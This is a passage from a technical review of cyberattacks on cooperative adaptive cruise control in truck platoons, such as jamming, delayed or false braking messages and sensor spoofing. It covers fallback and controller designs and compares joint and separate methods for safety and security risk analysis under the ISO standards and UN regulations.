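An attacker's timing can make the fallback more dangerous. Alipour-Fanid and colleagues simulated jamming between a leader and its follower 10,000 times, and in some runs the distance between them fell to zero. Jamming only while the leader was slowing down was about as dangerous as jamming the whole time. The simulated follower kept using the last acceleration it had received and never fell back to ACC, so these runs show the danger a fallback has to remove. A fallback that begins just as the leader brakes also leaves the follower the least room to respond.

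Some attacks may not trigger the fallback. In *Impacts of Constrained Sensing and Communication based Attacks on Vehicular Platoons*, Sun, Al-Hashimi and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker who delays messages. A delayed message arrives unaltered and with a valid signature, so it is harder to notice than jamming, which makes several messages in a row go missing. In the simulations, the delay could cause severe crashes, especially when the vehicles were slow to carry out acceleration commands. A strict limit on message age would stop much of this, but the car would then treat late messages as missing and fall back, so the attacker could still force the platoon to open its gaps.

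ACC can be attacked through its sensors. Sun and colleagues also simulated false radar and camera readings in a platoon that used only ACC, and found that they could cause collisions, even between cars whose sensors the attacker had left alone. This result probably overstates the risk to ordinary ACC. The simulated cars kept a fixed distance and reacted to the car behind as well as the car ahead, which lets an error spread in both directions. The attacker also knew how the controller worked and had to have equipment near the platoon. But a carmaker that relies on ACC as a safe fallback in any attack is assuming that the attacker can interfere only with radio messages, not with the sensors.

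### Ways to make the fallback safer

Some fallback designs reduce comfort only when messages are missing or false, while others reduce efficiency on every trip.

#### Estimating the missing acceleration

A car that loses contact can keep using the last acceleration it received or assume that the car ahead is holding its speed. Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and colleagues compared the two in *String Stability Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Under Jamming Attacks*. The last acceleration value soon goes out of date, which is how jamming caused crashes with the constant spacing controller, and the assumption of a steady speed is wrong as soon as the car ahead brakes.

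Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues (2015), in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, proposed using radar to estimate the acceleration of the car ahead when communication fails. This is difficult because radar measures speed, so the car has to calculate acceleration from changes in speed. If each speed reading has a typical error of 0.1 m/s, two readings a tenth of a second apart give an acceleration that is typically wrong by 1.4 m/s². Taking the readings half a second apart reduces the error to about 0.3 m/s², but the estimate is then a quarter of a second out of date.

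The estimate therefore allows a shorter gap than ACC, but not as short as real messages allow. It is most useful during the seconds in which the car is dropping back. Its main drawback is a less comfortable ride, because noise in the estimate makes the car speed up and slow down slightly when it doesn't need to.

Cars could also send their intended acceleration for the next few seconds, which *System-Theoretic Framework for Intent Sharing in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls intent sharing. A following car that already has this plan could use it during a short loss of messages. However, no plan includes an unexpected emergency stop, and a false plan would mislead the following car for longer than a single false value. The paper describes the loss of performance under unreliable communication as an open problem for several V2V protocols.

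#### Controllers that limit the effect of false data

Some controllers keep using messages during an attack but limit the damage those messages can do, so the car may not need to switch modes.

*Secure Platooning of Autonomous Vehicles Under Attacked GPS Data* (He, Hashemi and Johansson, 2020) considers an attacker who can change one vehicle's satellite position and speed to any value. Each vehicle predicts its position and corrects the prediction with every new measurement, up to a fixed limit. If the limit is half a metre, a position that is wrong by 100 metres shifts the estimate by no more than half a metre. With ten measurements a second, the estimate could still drift by 5 metres every second, so the method also needs radar or camera data and neighbours' measurements to identify the attacked vehicle. Even without an attack, the limit slows large but genuine corrections, for instance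 after a tunnel.

A recent design by Javidi-Niroumand, Das and colleagues, in *Gradient Descent Based Testing and Verification*, estimates the false part of the acceleration command that arrives by radio and subtracts it. The follower measures the leader's position and speed with its own sensors. The paper proves that the remaining errors, including the error in the estimate, stay within a limit. Javidi-Niroumand, Das and colleagues found that earlier designs lacked this guarantee for the estimate. The limit grows in proportion to the largest false value the attacker can send. The proof also assumes that the false value is constant, although an attacker has good reason to vary it. Eslami and Yu's proof more realistically allows the value to change, as long as it does not change too fast.

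The controller by Javidi-Niroumand and colleagues uses a time gap of 0.6 seconds plus a fixed distance, so the cars drive at least 17 metres apart at 100 km/h. That is more than three times the constant spacing gap but half the gap that Plexe's ACC needs.

Limiting the controller's error is not enough if the brakes cannot deliver what the controller requests. According to Lyons and colleagues, earlier work could only check afterwards which settings were safe, while their controller includes the braking limit from the start. The controller's guarantee would fail if the vehicle ahead stopped against an obstacle, as the leader did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

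#### Limits on acceleration and braking

A simpler measure is to limit what the cooperative function may do, whatever the messages contain. If a false message makes a follower accelerate at 2 m/s² while the car 5 metres ahead keeps its speed, the follower hits it after 2.2 seconds at a relative speed of 16 km/h. If the function may only accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the collision happens after 4.5 seconds at 8 km/h, which gives the detector, the driver or the emergency brake twice as long to react.

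The drawback appears when the platoon speeds up. If the leader accelerates from 80 to 100 km/h at 2 m/s² and the follower is limited to 0.5 m/s², the gap between them grows by 23 metres, and other cars may cut in.

A limit on braking, such as the 3.5 m/s² in ENSEMBLE's support function, protects the people behind the platoon from a false emergency stop, but it also limits braking in real emergencies. From 100 km/h, a car needs 110 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s² and 48 metres at 8 m/s². The limit is therefore safe only if the gap is long enough for a driver to take over, or if a separate system can brake harder.

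#### A longer gap at all times

If the cars already keep the gap that ACC needs, falling back to ACC changes very little. No car has to brake to widen the gap, so an attacker gains almost nothing by triggering the fallback.

ENSEMBLE, for example, moved to a longer gap. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a time gap of 0.8 seconds with the driver responsible led to ASIL D. The partners considered the resulting requirements too strict for a first product and chose gaps of around 1.5 seconds. The later hazard analysis used 1.4 seconds. At 90 km/h, going from 0.8 to 1.5 seconds lengthens the gap from 20 to about 38 metres.

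Always keeping a gap long enough for the car's own sensors is probably the most dependable option, because it works even if nobody detects the attack. It also sacrifices the most in normal driving, since the platoon gives up road space and fuel savings on every trip to protect against an attack that may never happen. A car could instead lengthen its gap only when reception gets worse. This sacrifices less, but it lets a jammer control how far apart the cars drive.

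#### Independent emergency braking

Emergency braking does not reduce efficiency as long as it stays inactive. In the example with the 5-metre gap, ACC did not prevent the collision when the car ahead braked at 3.5 m/s². If an emergency brake requests a deceleration of 8 m/s² half a second after the car ahead starts to brake, the gap never falls below 2.7 metres, even with a brake lag of 0.5 seconds.

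The next car in the platoon then has a harder problem, because the car in front of it brakes more than twice as hard as the first car to brake. If they all stop from 100 km/h with 5-metre gaps, each car has to copy the braking of the one ahead within 0.18 seconds. Without messages, a car has time for only one or two radar readings.

The system also has to tolerate 5-metre gaps. At its usual settings, the emergency brake may stop the car needlessly, which is uncomfortable for the occupants and dangerous for the vehicles behind. If the carmaker makes it less sensitive to allow close following, it will react later in a real emergency. With a gap of a second or more, the carmaker can leave the settings largely unchanged.

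## Analysing hazards and threats together

Some protections against false messages create hazards of their own. For example, a filter can discard a genuine braking message. Safety engineers and security analysts each tend to see only part of such a problem, so researchers have developed several ways to combine the two kinds of analysis.

The platooning support function analysed by Pezzano and colleagues is a good example because it has only one safety goal, to prevent rear-end collisions after unintended braking (ASIL B). Every truck has a driver, the time gap is 1.4 seconds, and the function brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s². The person most at risk is the driver of a car one second behind the last truck.

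### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, describe the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434. For the platoon, the steps are roughly these:

1. Define the system and list its assets, which are the things worth protecting. One asset is the message in which a truck reports its intended braking.
2. Describe the threat scenarios. In one of them, an insider attacker sends a false braking message and the last truck brakes on a clear road.
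3. Rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A potentially fatal collision is severe.
4. Work out the attack paths. Here the attacker takes control of the radio unit in the truck ahead and has it sign the false message.
5. Rate how feasible each path is.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

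None of these steps uses exposure, since an attacker can choose the moment.

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for what the attacker needs, and the last column of the table applies it to the false braking message. These points and all the threat ratings for the platoon below are illustrative, because a real analysis would have to examine a particular radio unit.

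| What the attacker needs | Points | False braking message |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, up to 19 for more than six months | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for several experts | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult | 4 |
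| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several custom-made items | 4 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The false message has 21 points, so its feasibility is low. An attacker who owns the truck has unlimited opportunity, which reduces the total to 17 and makes the feasibility medium.

The standard's example matrix then gives the risk value:

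| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The false message gets a 3, or a 4 if the attacker owns the truck.

The choice of method can change this result. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that the other two example methods rate every attack that requires physical access as very low, however poorly the maker has protected the unit. The false message would then get only a 2, which is hard to justify if the attacker owns the truck. The points method can give the same hardware attack any of the four ratings, depending on what the analyst assumes about the attacker.

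### Carrying safety goals into the threat analysis

The simplest way to connect the two analyses is to give the security analysts the safety goals. Förster, Loderhose and colleagues (2019) do this in *Safety goals in vehicle security analyses*, where each safety goal becomes an additional security goal and the analysts rate how feasible it would be to violate it. The risk rating also uses the severity and controllability classes that the safety experts have already chosen. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis* supports this order on practical grounds, because companies usually do the safety analysis first.

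For the platoon, the analysts would start from unintended braking and ask how an attacker could cause it. This would lead them to consider jamming, because if messages stop, the trucks fall back to ACC and brake to open their gaps. An analyst who starts from the message format might list jamming only as a loss of service.

If the fallback ACC keeps a 2-second gap and uses Plexe's control law, each truck following at 90 km/h has to drop back 15 metres. In a platoon of seven, the last truck slows by about 15 km/h but never brakes harder than 0.75 m/s², which an attentive driver behind it can easily handle.

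The drawback is that the analysts look only for threats to existing goals, so they would overlook the support function's cases where braking messages are missing.

The results of a hazard analysis can also guide tests. *SaSeVAL* (2021) uses the safety concerns from the analysis to select attacks from a library of threats. Testers of the platoon would then try false braking messages before attacks that only reveal a truck's fuel consumption.

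### Adding threats to the hazard analysis

SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment; Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines the ISO 26262 hazard analysis with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For instance, a false braking message from someone who pretends to be the truck ahead is spoofing, and jamming is denial of service.

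SAHARA rates each threat on three scales:

- Required resources (R), from 0 for no special tools to 3 for advanced tools.
- Required know-how (K), from 0 for none to 2 for detailed knowledge of the system.
- Threat criticality (T), from 0 for no effect to 3 for a possible danger to life.

A threat's security level, on a scale from 0 to 4, rises with the criticality of the threat and falls with the resources and know-how that the attack requires. Engineers can use the level to decide how many countermeasures the threat needs.

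According to *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017), threats with a criticality (T) above 2 also go to the safety engineers. This depends only on T, so the safety engineers receive the false braking message even if its security level is low because sending it requires special tools and expert knowledge. This is a good rule, because an attack that is difficult today may become easy once somebody publishes a tool for it.

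SAHARA's scales are coarser than those of ISO/SAE 21434. A truck's owner and a thief with an hour's access to the truck may need the same tools and know-how, so SAHARA rates them alike, although the owner has a much better opportunity. The method also offers little help with finding threats. *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, by Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, describes its rating scheme as sophisticated but finds no clear direction on how to identify a system's risks.

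### Starting from unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control a system, rather than broken parts or attackers. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, identify commands that could be unsafe and then look for reasons the system might give them. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the last step. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) notes that ISO 21448 recommends STPA for automated driving functions.

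A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the platooning controller's request to brake, they could look like this:

| Problem with the request | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The truck ahead brakes, but its message gets lost |
| The controller gives it when it should not | A false message reports braking |
| It comes too early or too late | The controller waits for radar to confirm a true message |
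| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Jamming hides the end of the braking |

In the last example, the truck ahead brakes briefly and an attacker jams the radio before the truck reports that it has stopped braking. If the follower keeps using the last value it received, as the controllers in Eclipse SUMO do, it continues braking at up to 3.5 m/s² until its driver intervenes. This attack needs no credentials or false messages, yet it violates the safety goal more seriously than the gentle fallback described above.

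STPA can also reveal hazards that involve neither a fault nor an attacker. For example, the truck ahead may leave the motorway and brake on the slip road. It correctly reports its braking, but if the follower still treats it as the truck ahead, the follower brakes on the motorway even though the road ahead is clear.

### What each analysis would have missed

The table lists six causes of unintended braking. Causes that lead to the same braking have the same ASIL, because the ASIL applies to the hazard, but each attack has its own risk value.

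| Cause | Hazard analysis alone | Threat analysis alone | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last truck's controller requests braking because of a fault | Finds it | Misses it | ASIL B |
| A faulty sensor in the truck ahead reports braking | May miss it if it covers only one truck | Misses it | ASIL B |
| An insider sends a false braking message | Finds the hazard but not the attack | Finds it | Severe impact, low to medium feasibility: risk 3 to 4 |
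| Jamming makes the trucks open their gaps | Treats it as a rare radio fault | May treat it only as a loss of service | Moderate impact, high feasibility: risk 3 |
| Jamming hides the end of the braking | May miss it | May treat it only as a loss of service | Severe impact, high feasibility: risk 5 |
| The truck ahead leaves and truthfully reports braking | Misses it, as nothing is broken | Misses it, as nobody attacks | Same hazard as ASIL B, but under ISO 21448, which has no ASIL |

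Jamming gets 9 points for feasibility if it can begin at any time and 12 if the attacker has to wait for the truck ahead to brake. Both totals count as high feasibility. The highest risk in the table therefore comes from a fairly simple attack, and it arises only because of how the receiving truck handles old data. To identify this risk, a security analyst would need to know the control law, and a safety engineer would need to expect jamming just as the truck ahead brakes.

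Li and colleagues offer a matrix that would put all six ratings on one scale. It combines controllability, severity and attack feasibility into a single risk level, then translates that level into both an ASIL and a security risk level. In the platoon, jamming is so feasible that the matrix gives the gentle braking that follows (S1, C1) the same ASIL B as the false message (S3, C1). ISO 26262, however, rates every S1, C1 hazard QM.

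The matrix also takes the highest of the four impact ratings as the severity, so an attack that only reveals where a truck has been could get an ASIL even though it cannot hurt anyone. The engineers can avoid both problems by keeping the two ratings separate and noting which attacks lead to which hazard.

### Requirements and the conflicts between them

The engineers can now derive requirements from the causes, some for the truck that sends a message and others for the truck that acts on it.

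| Requirement | Cause it addresses | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes refuse platooning requests above 3.5 m/s² | All unintended braking | Receiving |
| A braking request expires after 0.5 seconds unless a new message or the radar confirms it | Jamming that hides the end of the braking | Receiving |
| The controller compares reported braking with radar | False messages and sensor faults | Receiving |
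| The controller ignores a truck that has left the lane | True messages from a departing truck | Receiving |
| The trucks brake gently when they open their gaps | Jamming during steady driving | Receiving |
| The sender compares its acceleration sensor with its wheel speeds | Sensor faults | Sending |
| Diagnostic and update access to the radio unit requires authentication | Insider attackers | Sending |

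With the second requirement, jamming can make the follower brake for only half a second too long, which slows it by about 6 km/h. The impact drops to moderate, and the risk value drops from 5 to 3.

Published attacks support the last requirement. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four involved an attack on a cryptographic calculation, so stronger signatures would not have been the obvious remedy for most of the ten.

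#### A plausibility check can delay real braking

Comparing reported braking with radar is a sensible defence against false messages, but it delays the follower's braking. A message reports intended braking, and the brakes of the truck ahead may need half a second to respond. Once that truck is slowing at 3.5 m/s², the radar needs another 0.3 seconds to measure a speed difference of 1 m/s. A follower that waits for the radar therefore starts to brake 0.8 seconds late. At 90 km/h, this delay uses up 20 of the 35 metres between the trucks. It would use up the whole of the 0.8-second gap that ENSEMBLE originally planned.

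The follower could instead brake at once and stop braking if the radar has not confirmed the message after 0.8 seconds. It would then respond to true messages without delay. A false message would slow the truck by about 10 km/h. If the driver of a car one second behind did nothing, the car would reach the truck after about nine seconds, compared with about 3.8 seconds if the truck kept braking. This looks like the better compromise for the support function, though an attacker could still annoy drivers by repeating the false message.

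The choice would be more difficult for the driverless function. It can brake much harder, so even a short false stop could be dangerous, but its trucks also drive far too close together for it to wait for confirmation.

*Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, by Fockel, Schubert and colleagues from Fraunhofer and BMW, shows how software can trace the effect of such a plausibility check. They generate a tree of faults and attacks from the system's requirements. In their example, a car determines its position from both satellite data and its own sensors. With the check, both inputs have to be wrong in the same way to produce a wrong output, when otherwise one wrong input would be enough.

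When a check fails, the system sends no output, which can also be dangerous. But the example lists a missing input and a component crash as the causes of a missing output, and omits failed checks. Engineers who use such a tool should make sure it includes both the benefits and the side effects of each protection.

#### Signatures, updates and gaps

Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, also use a platoon as their case study. They identify communication as one of the main points of conflict between safety and security, because encryption protects messages but delays them. They suggest, among other things, processing safety-critical data immediately and reserving thorough security measures for other data. This would be a mistake for the braking message, because an attacker would most like to forge that one. Modern chips can check signatures quickly, so the conflict is smaller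 than it sounds, except when an attacker floods the radio channel.

Software updates improve security but take trucks out of service. One useful suggestion is to give each truck two memory banks, so that it can install an update in one while running on the other.

The requirement to brake gently after jamming also has a drawback, because the trucks stay close together for longer without messages and depend on radar and automatic emergency braking during that time.

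### Whether joint methods find more

There is surprisingly little evidence that analysing hazards and threats together finds more than analysing them separately, and much of it comes from people who developed one of the methods.

Li and colleagues did a case study of a car's automatic emergency braking. They started with the unsafe command to brake when no obstacle is close and traced it to attacks on the lidar, a laser distance sensor, and on the brake controller. They rated the hazard ASIL C and found six conflicts between security requirements, such as authentication, and requirements for short delays.

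This shows that the method can handle a realistic system. The study does not test whether it finds more hazards or threats than other methods would on the same car. It compares the methods only by their features, such as whether they consider human drivers.

The ASIL also depends on small differences in scoring. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* gives the deception of the lidar 14 points, the lowest total that counts as medium feasibility. One point fewer would result in ASIL D. The score of 2 for expertise is not on the standard's scale. Replacing it with the next higher value (3) would leave the ASIL unchanged, but replacing it with the next lower one (0) would raise the ASIL to D.

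Lee and Madnick (2021) analysed software updates for a fleet of driverless taxis in *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*. They used their own method, Cybersafety, which builds on STPA, and counted results to compare it with CHASSIS, a joint safety and security method that uses diagrams of how people could use and misuse a system.

| Requirements about | Cybersafety | CHASSIS |
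|---|---|---|
| Management | 7 | 2 |
| Organisation and operations | 14 | 7 |
| Vehicle design | 13 | 10 |
| IT infrastructure | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

The difference is much smaller for vehicle design than for the other categories. A higher count may also reflect smaller or less important requirements, and CHASSIS produced some requirements that Cybersafety did not, such as defences against incorrect updates caused by human error. Both methods analyse safety and security together, so the study provides little evidence on whether joint analysis is better than separate analysis.

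Lee and Madnick also checked their recommendations against the remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee and concluded that following them would probably have reduced the risk. This is encouraging, but it is easier to recommend the right defence against an attack that is already well known.

Cioroaica and colleagues compared four methods on one platoon. FMVEA, the only one not yet mentioned, examines each component for both failures and vulnerabilities.

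| Method | Effort | Would different teams get similar results? | Requires expertise in the application | Rates risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Low | Yes | No | Yes |
| SAHARA | Medium | Yes | No | Yes |
| CHASSIS | Medium | No | Yes | No |
| STPA-Sec | High | No | Yes | No |

These are the researchers' own judgements. They neither had several teams repeat the analysis nor measured the effort, but they cite a study of an autonomous boat in which STPA-Sec took almost twice as much effort as FMVEA, and CHASSIS about 50% more. The pattern is plausible. Methods that leave more to the analyst may reveal more unusual hazards, but they depend more on who does the work. FMVEA can miss threats to the system as a whole because it analyses one component at a time.

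Reviews have found large gaps in the joint methods. Chockalingam and colleagues examined seven, and only one covered deciding which risks need treatment. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a review of 68 methods, 49 of which did not address how to resolve conflicts, although conflicts are one of the best reasons to combine the analyses. They also cite a review of 14 methods that found no large case studies.

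#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, criticise existing joint methods because most only place a hazard analysis and a threat analysis side by side. Li, Liu and Li instead model how strongly faults and attacks depend on each other. Suppose a fault and a successful attack each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given period. The chance of both is 0.01% if they are independent, but 1% if they always occur together.

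In the model, a joint failure becomes more likely as this dependence increases and less likely if the maker installs security patches promptly. This is a good reason not to assume independence. However, the results come from simulations with chosen values, so a carmaker would need real data to measure the dependence in its own vehicles.

Much other recent work makes joint analysis more systematic. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) uses one system description to analyse both hazards and threats in the software that recognises a car's surroundings. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* adds hazards that arise without a fault or an attack, like the departing truck. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) connects STRIDE to a public catalogue of attack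 patterns, which could help with the weakness that Cioroaica and colleagues saw in SAHARA. In *Using Attack and Failure Propagation Analysis for Context-Aware Security Control Suggestions*, Trentinaglia, Koch and Bodden use trees of faults and attacks to suggest countermeasures.

A better test would give the same function to several teams, with some analysing hazards and threats together and others analysing them separately with normal handovers. Independent experts would assess which hazards and conflicts each team found and how long it took. Until somebody does this, examples like the hidden end of braking support joint analysis better than the published comparisons do.

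### The case for separate analyses

In a 1999 paper quoted by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, Eames and Moffett considered it inappropriate in most situations to unify safety and security risk analysis into a single procedure. They preferred to harmonise the existing techniques so that specialists could keep using the ones they know.

Someone who can judge whether a driver will brake in time may know little about how to extract a key from a chip. A joint team therefore needs both kinds of expert, but they don't all need to attend every meeting.

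The two analyses also change at different rates. A newly published flaw in a radio unit can raise the feasibility of an attack from low to high in a day, while the severity of a rear-end collision at 90 km/h stays the same. If both ratings are in one document with one approval process, each new flaw may delay approval of the whole document.

Workload also matters. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps separate teams but uses ten tables in the concept phase and sixteen in product development to record how safety and security affect each other. With so many tables, a small supplier may well fill them in without much thought.

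Handovers between safety and security teams often fail in practice. Fockel and colleagues write that the two groups work in isolation from each other, which makes communication harder and development more expensive. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a European survey in which most automotive organisations did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. A handover could also easily leave out a detail such as the controller's use of old values.

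In *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues propose a middle way in which the teams compare their documents at eight fixed points, four during design and four during testing. At the second point, for instance, the teams check whether the hazard analysis and the cybersecurity goals assume the same likelihoods and consequences. Skoglund and colleagues consider eight points the minimum, but they have not evaluated the proposal, and they based it partly on draft standards.

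For a function like platooning support, separate analyses with a few joint sessions seem the most sensible choice. The teams could work together through the four ways a braking request can be unsafe, since there are only a few such commands. They could meet again once both have chosen countermeasures, when conflicts like the delayed braking become visible. They also need a rule for later changes. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* recommends reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, and whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears.

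### What standards and approval rules require

None of the main standards requires a single joint analysis. The table gives the published editions and summarises their position on coordination.

| Text | Position on coordination |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Organisations must set up communication between functional safety and cybersecurity |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Covers hazards without a fault or an attack, and leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 |
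| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Organisations must identify related disciplines, such as functional safety, and set up communication with them |
| UN Regulation 155 (2021) | Manufacturers must manage cybersecurity risks to get a vehicle approved, but need no joint analysis with functional safety |

Skoglund and colleagues point out that the standards give little guidance on how to put the duty to communicate into practice. A company could probably comply by holding regular meetings and keeping a shared list of interactions, even if nobody compared the assumptions behind the ratings.

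UN Regulation 155 has more force than the ISO standards because manufacturers must comply with it to get approval in the countries that apply it. The EU has made it part of its General Safety Regulation. The threats listed in its annex include false V2V messages during platooning. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping also requires manufacturers to consider attacks that affect vehicle safety. Amendments can change the details, so manufacturers have to check the text in force when they apply.

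#### Hazards between two makers' trucks

Suppose maker A's truck sends a false braking message, maker B's truck brakes in response, and a car hits B's truck from behind. 5GAA would generally hold the vehicle that acts on the data, here B's truck, responsible for preventing the collision, even though B cannot inspect A's systems.

ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 do not fit this situation well, because they provide for agreements that divide the work between a customer and a supplier, and two truckmakers whose vehicles meet on the road are not customer and supplier. UN Regulation 155 makes each manufacturer responsible for its own vehicle types. Both trucks could therefore have valid approvals even though neither maker has analysed the hazard that arises between the trucks.

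Liability law deals with the question only after a crash. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If both trucks are defective and contribute to the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either maker. An attacker's involvement does not reduce a maker's liability for a defect. These rules protect the injured person but leave A and B to argue about how to divide the cost.

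The makers can settle much of this in advance in the platooning protocol's specification. It could state which requirements apply to the sending truck and which to the receiving one, and who has to tell whom about a newly discovered flaw. It could also require each truck to store the signed messages that made it brake. B could then prove that the message came from a truck with A's credentials, though not whether an attacker or a faulty sensor caused it.
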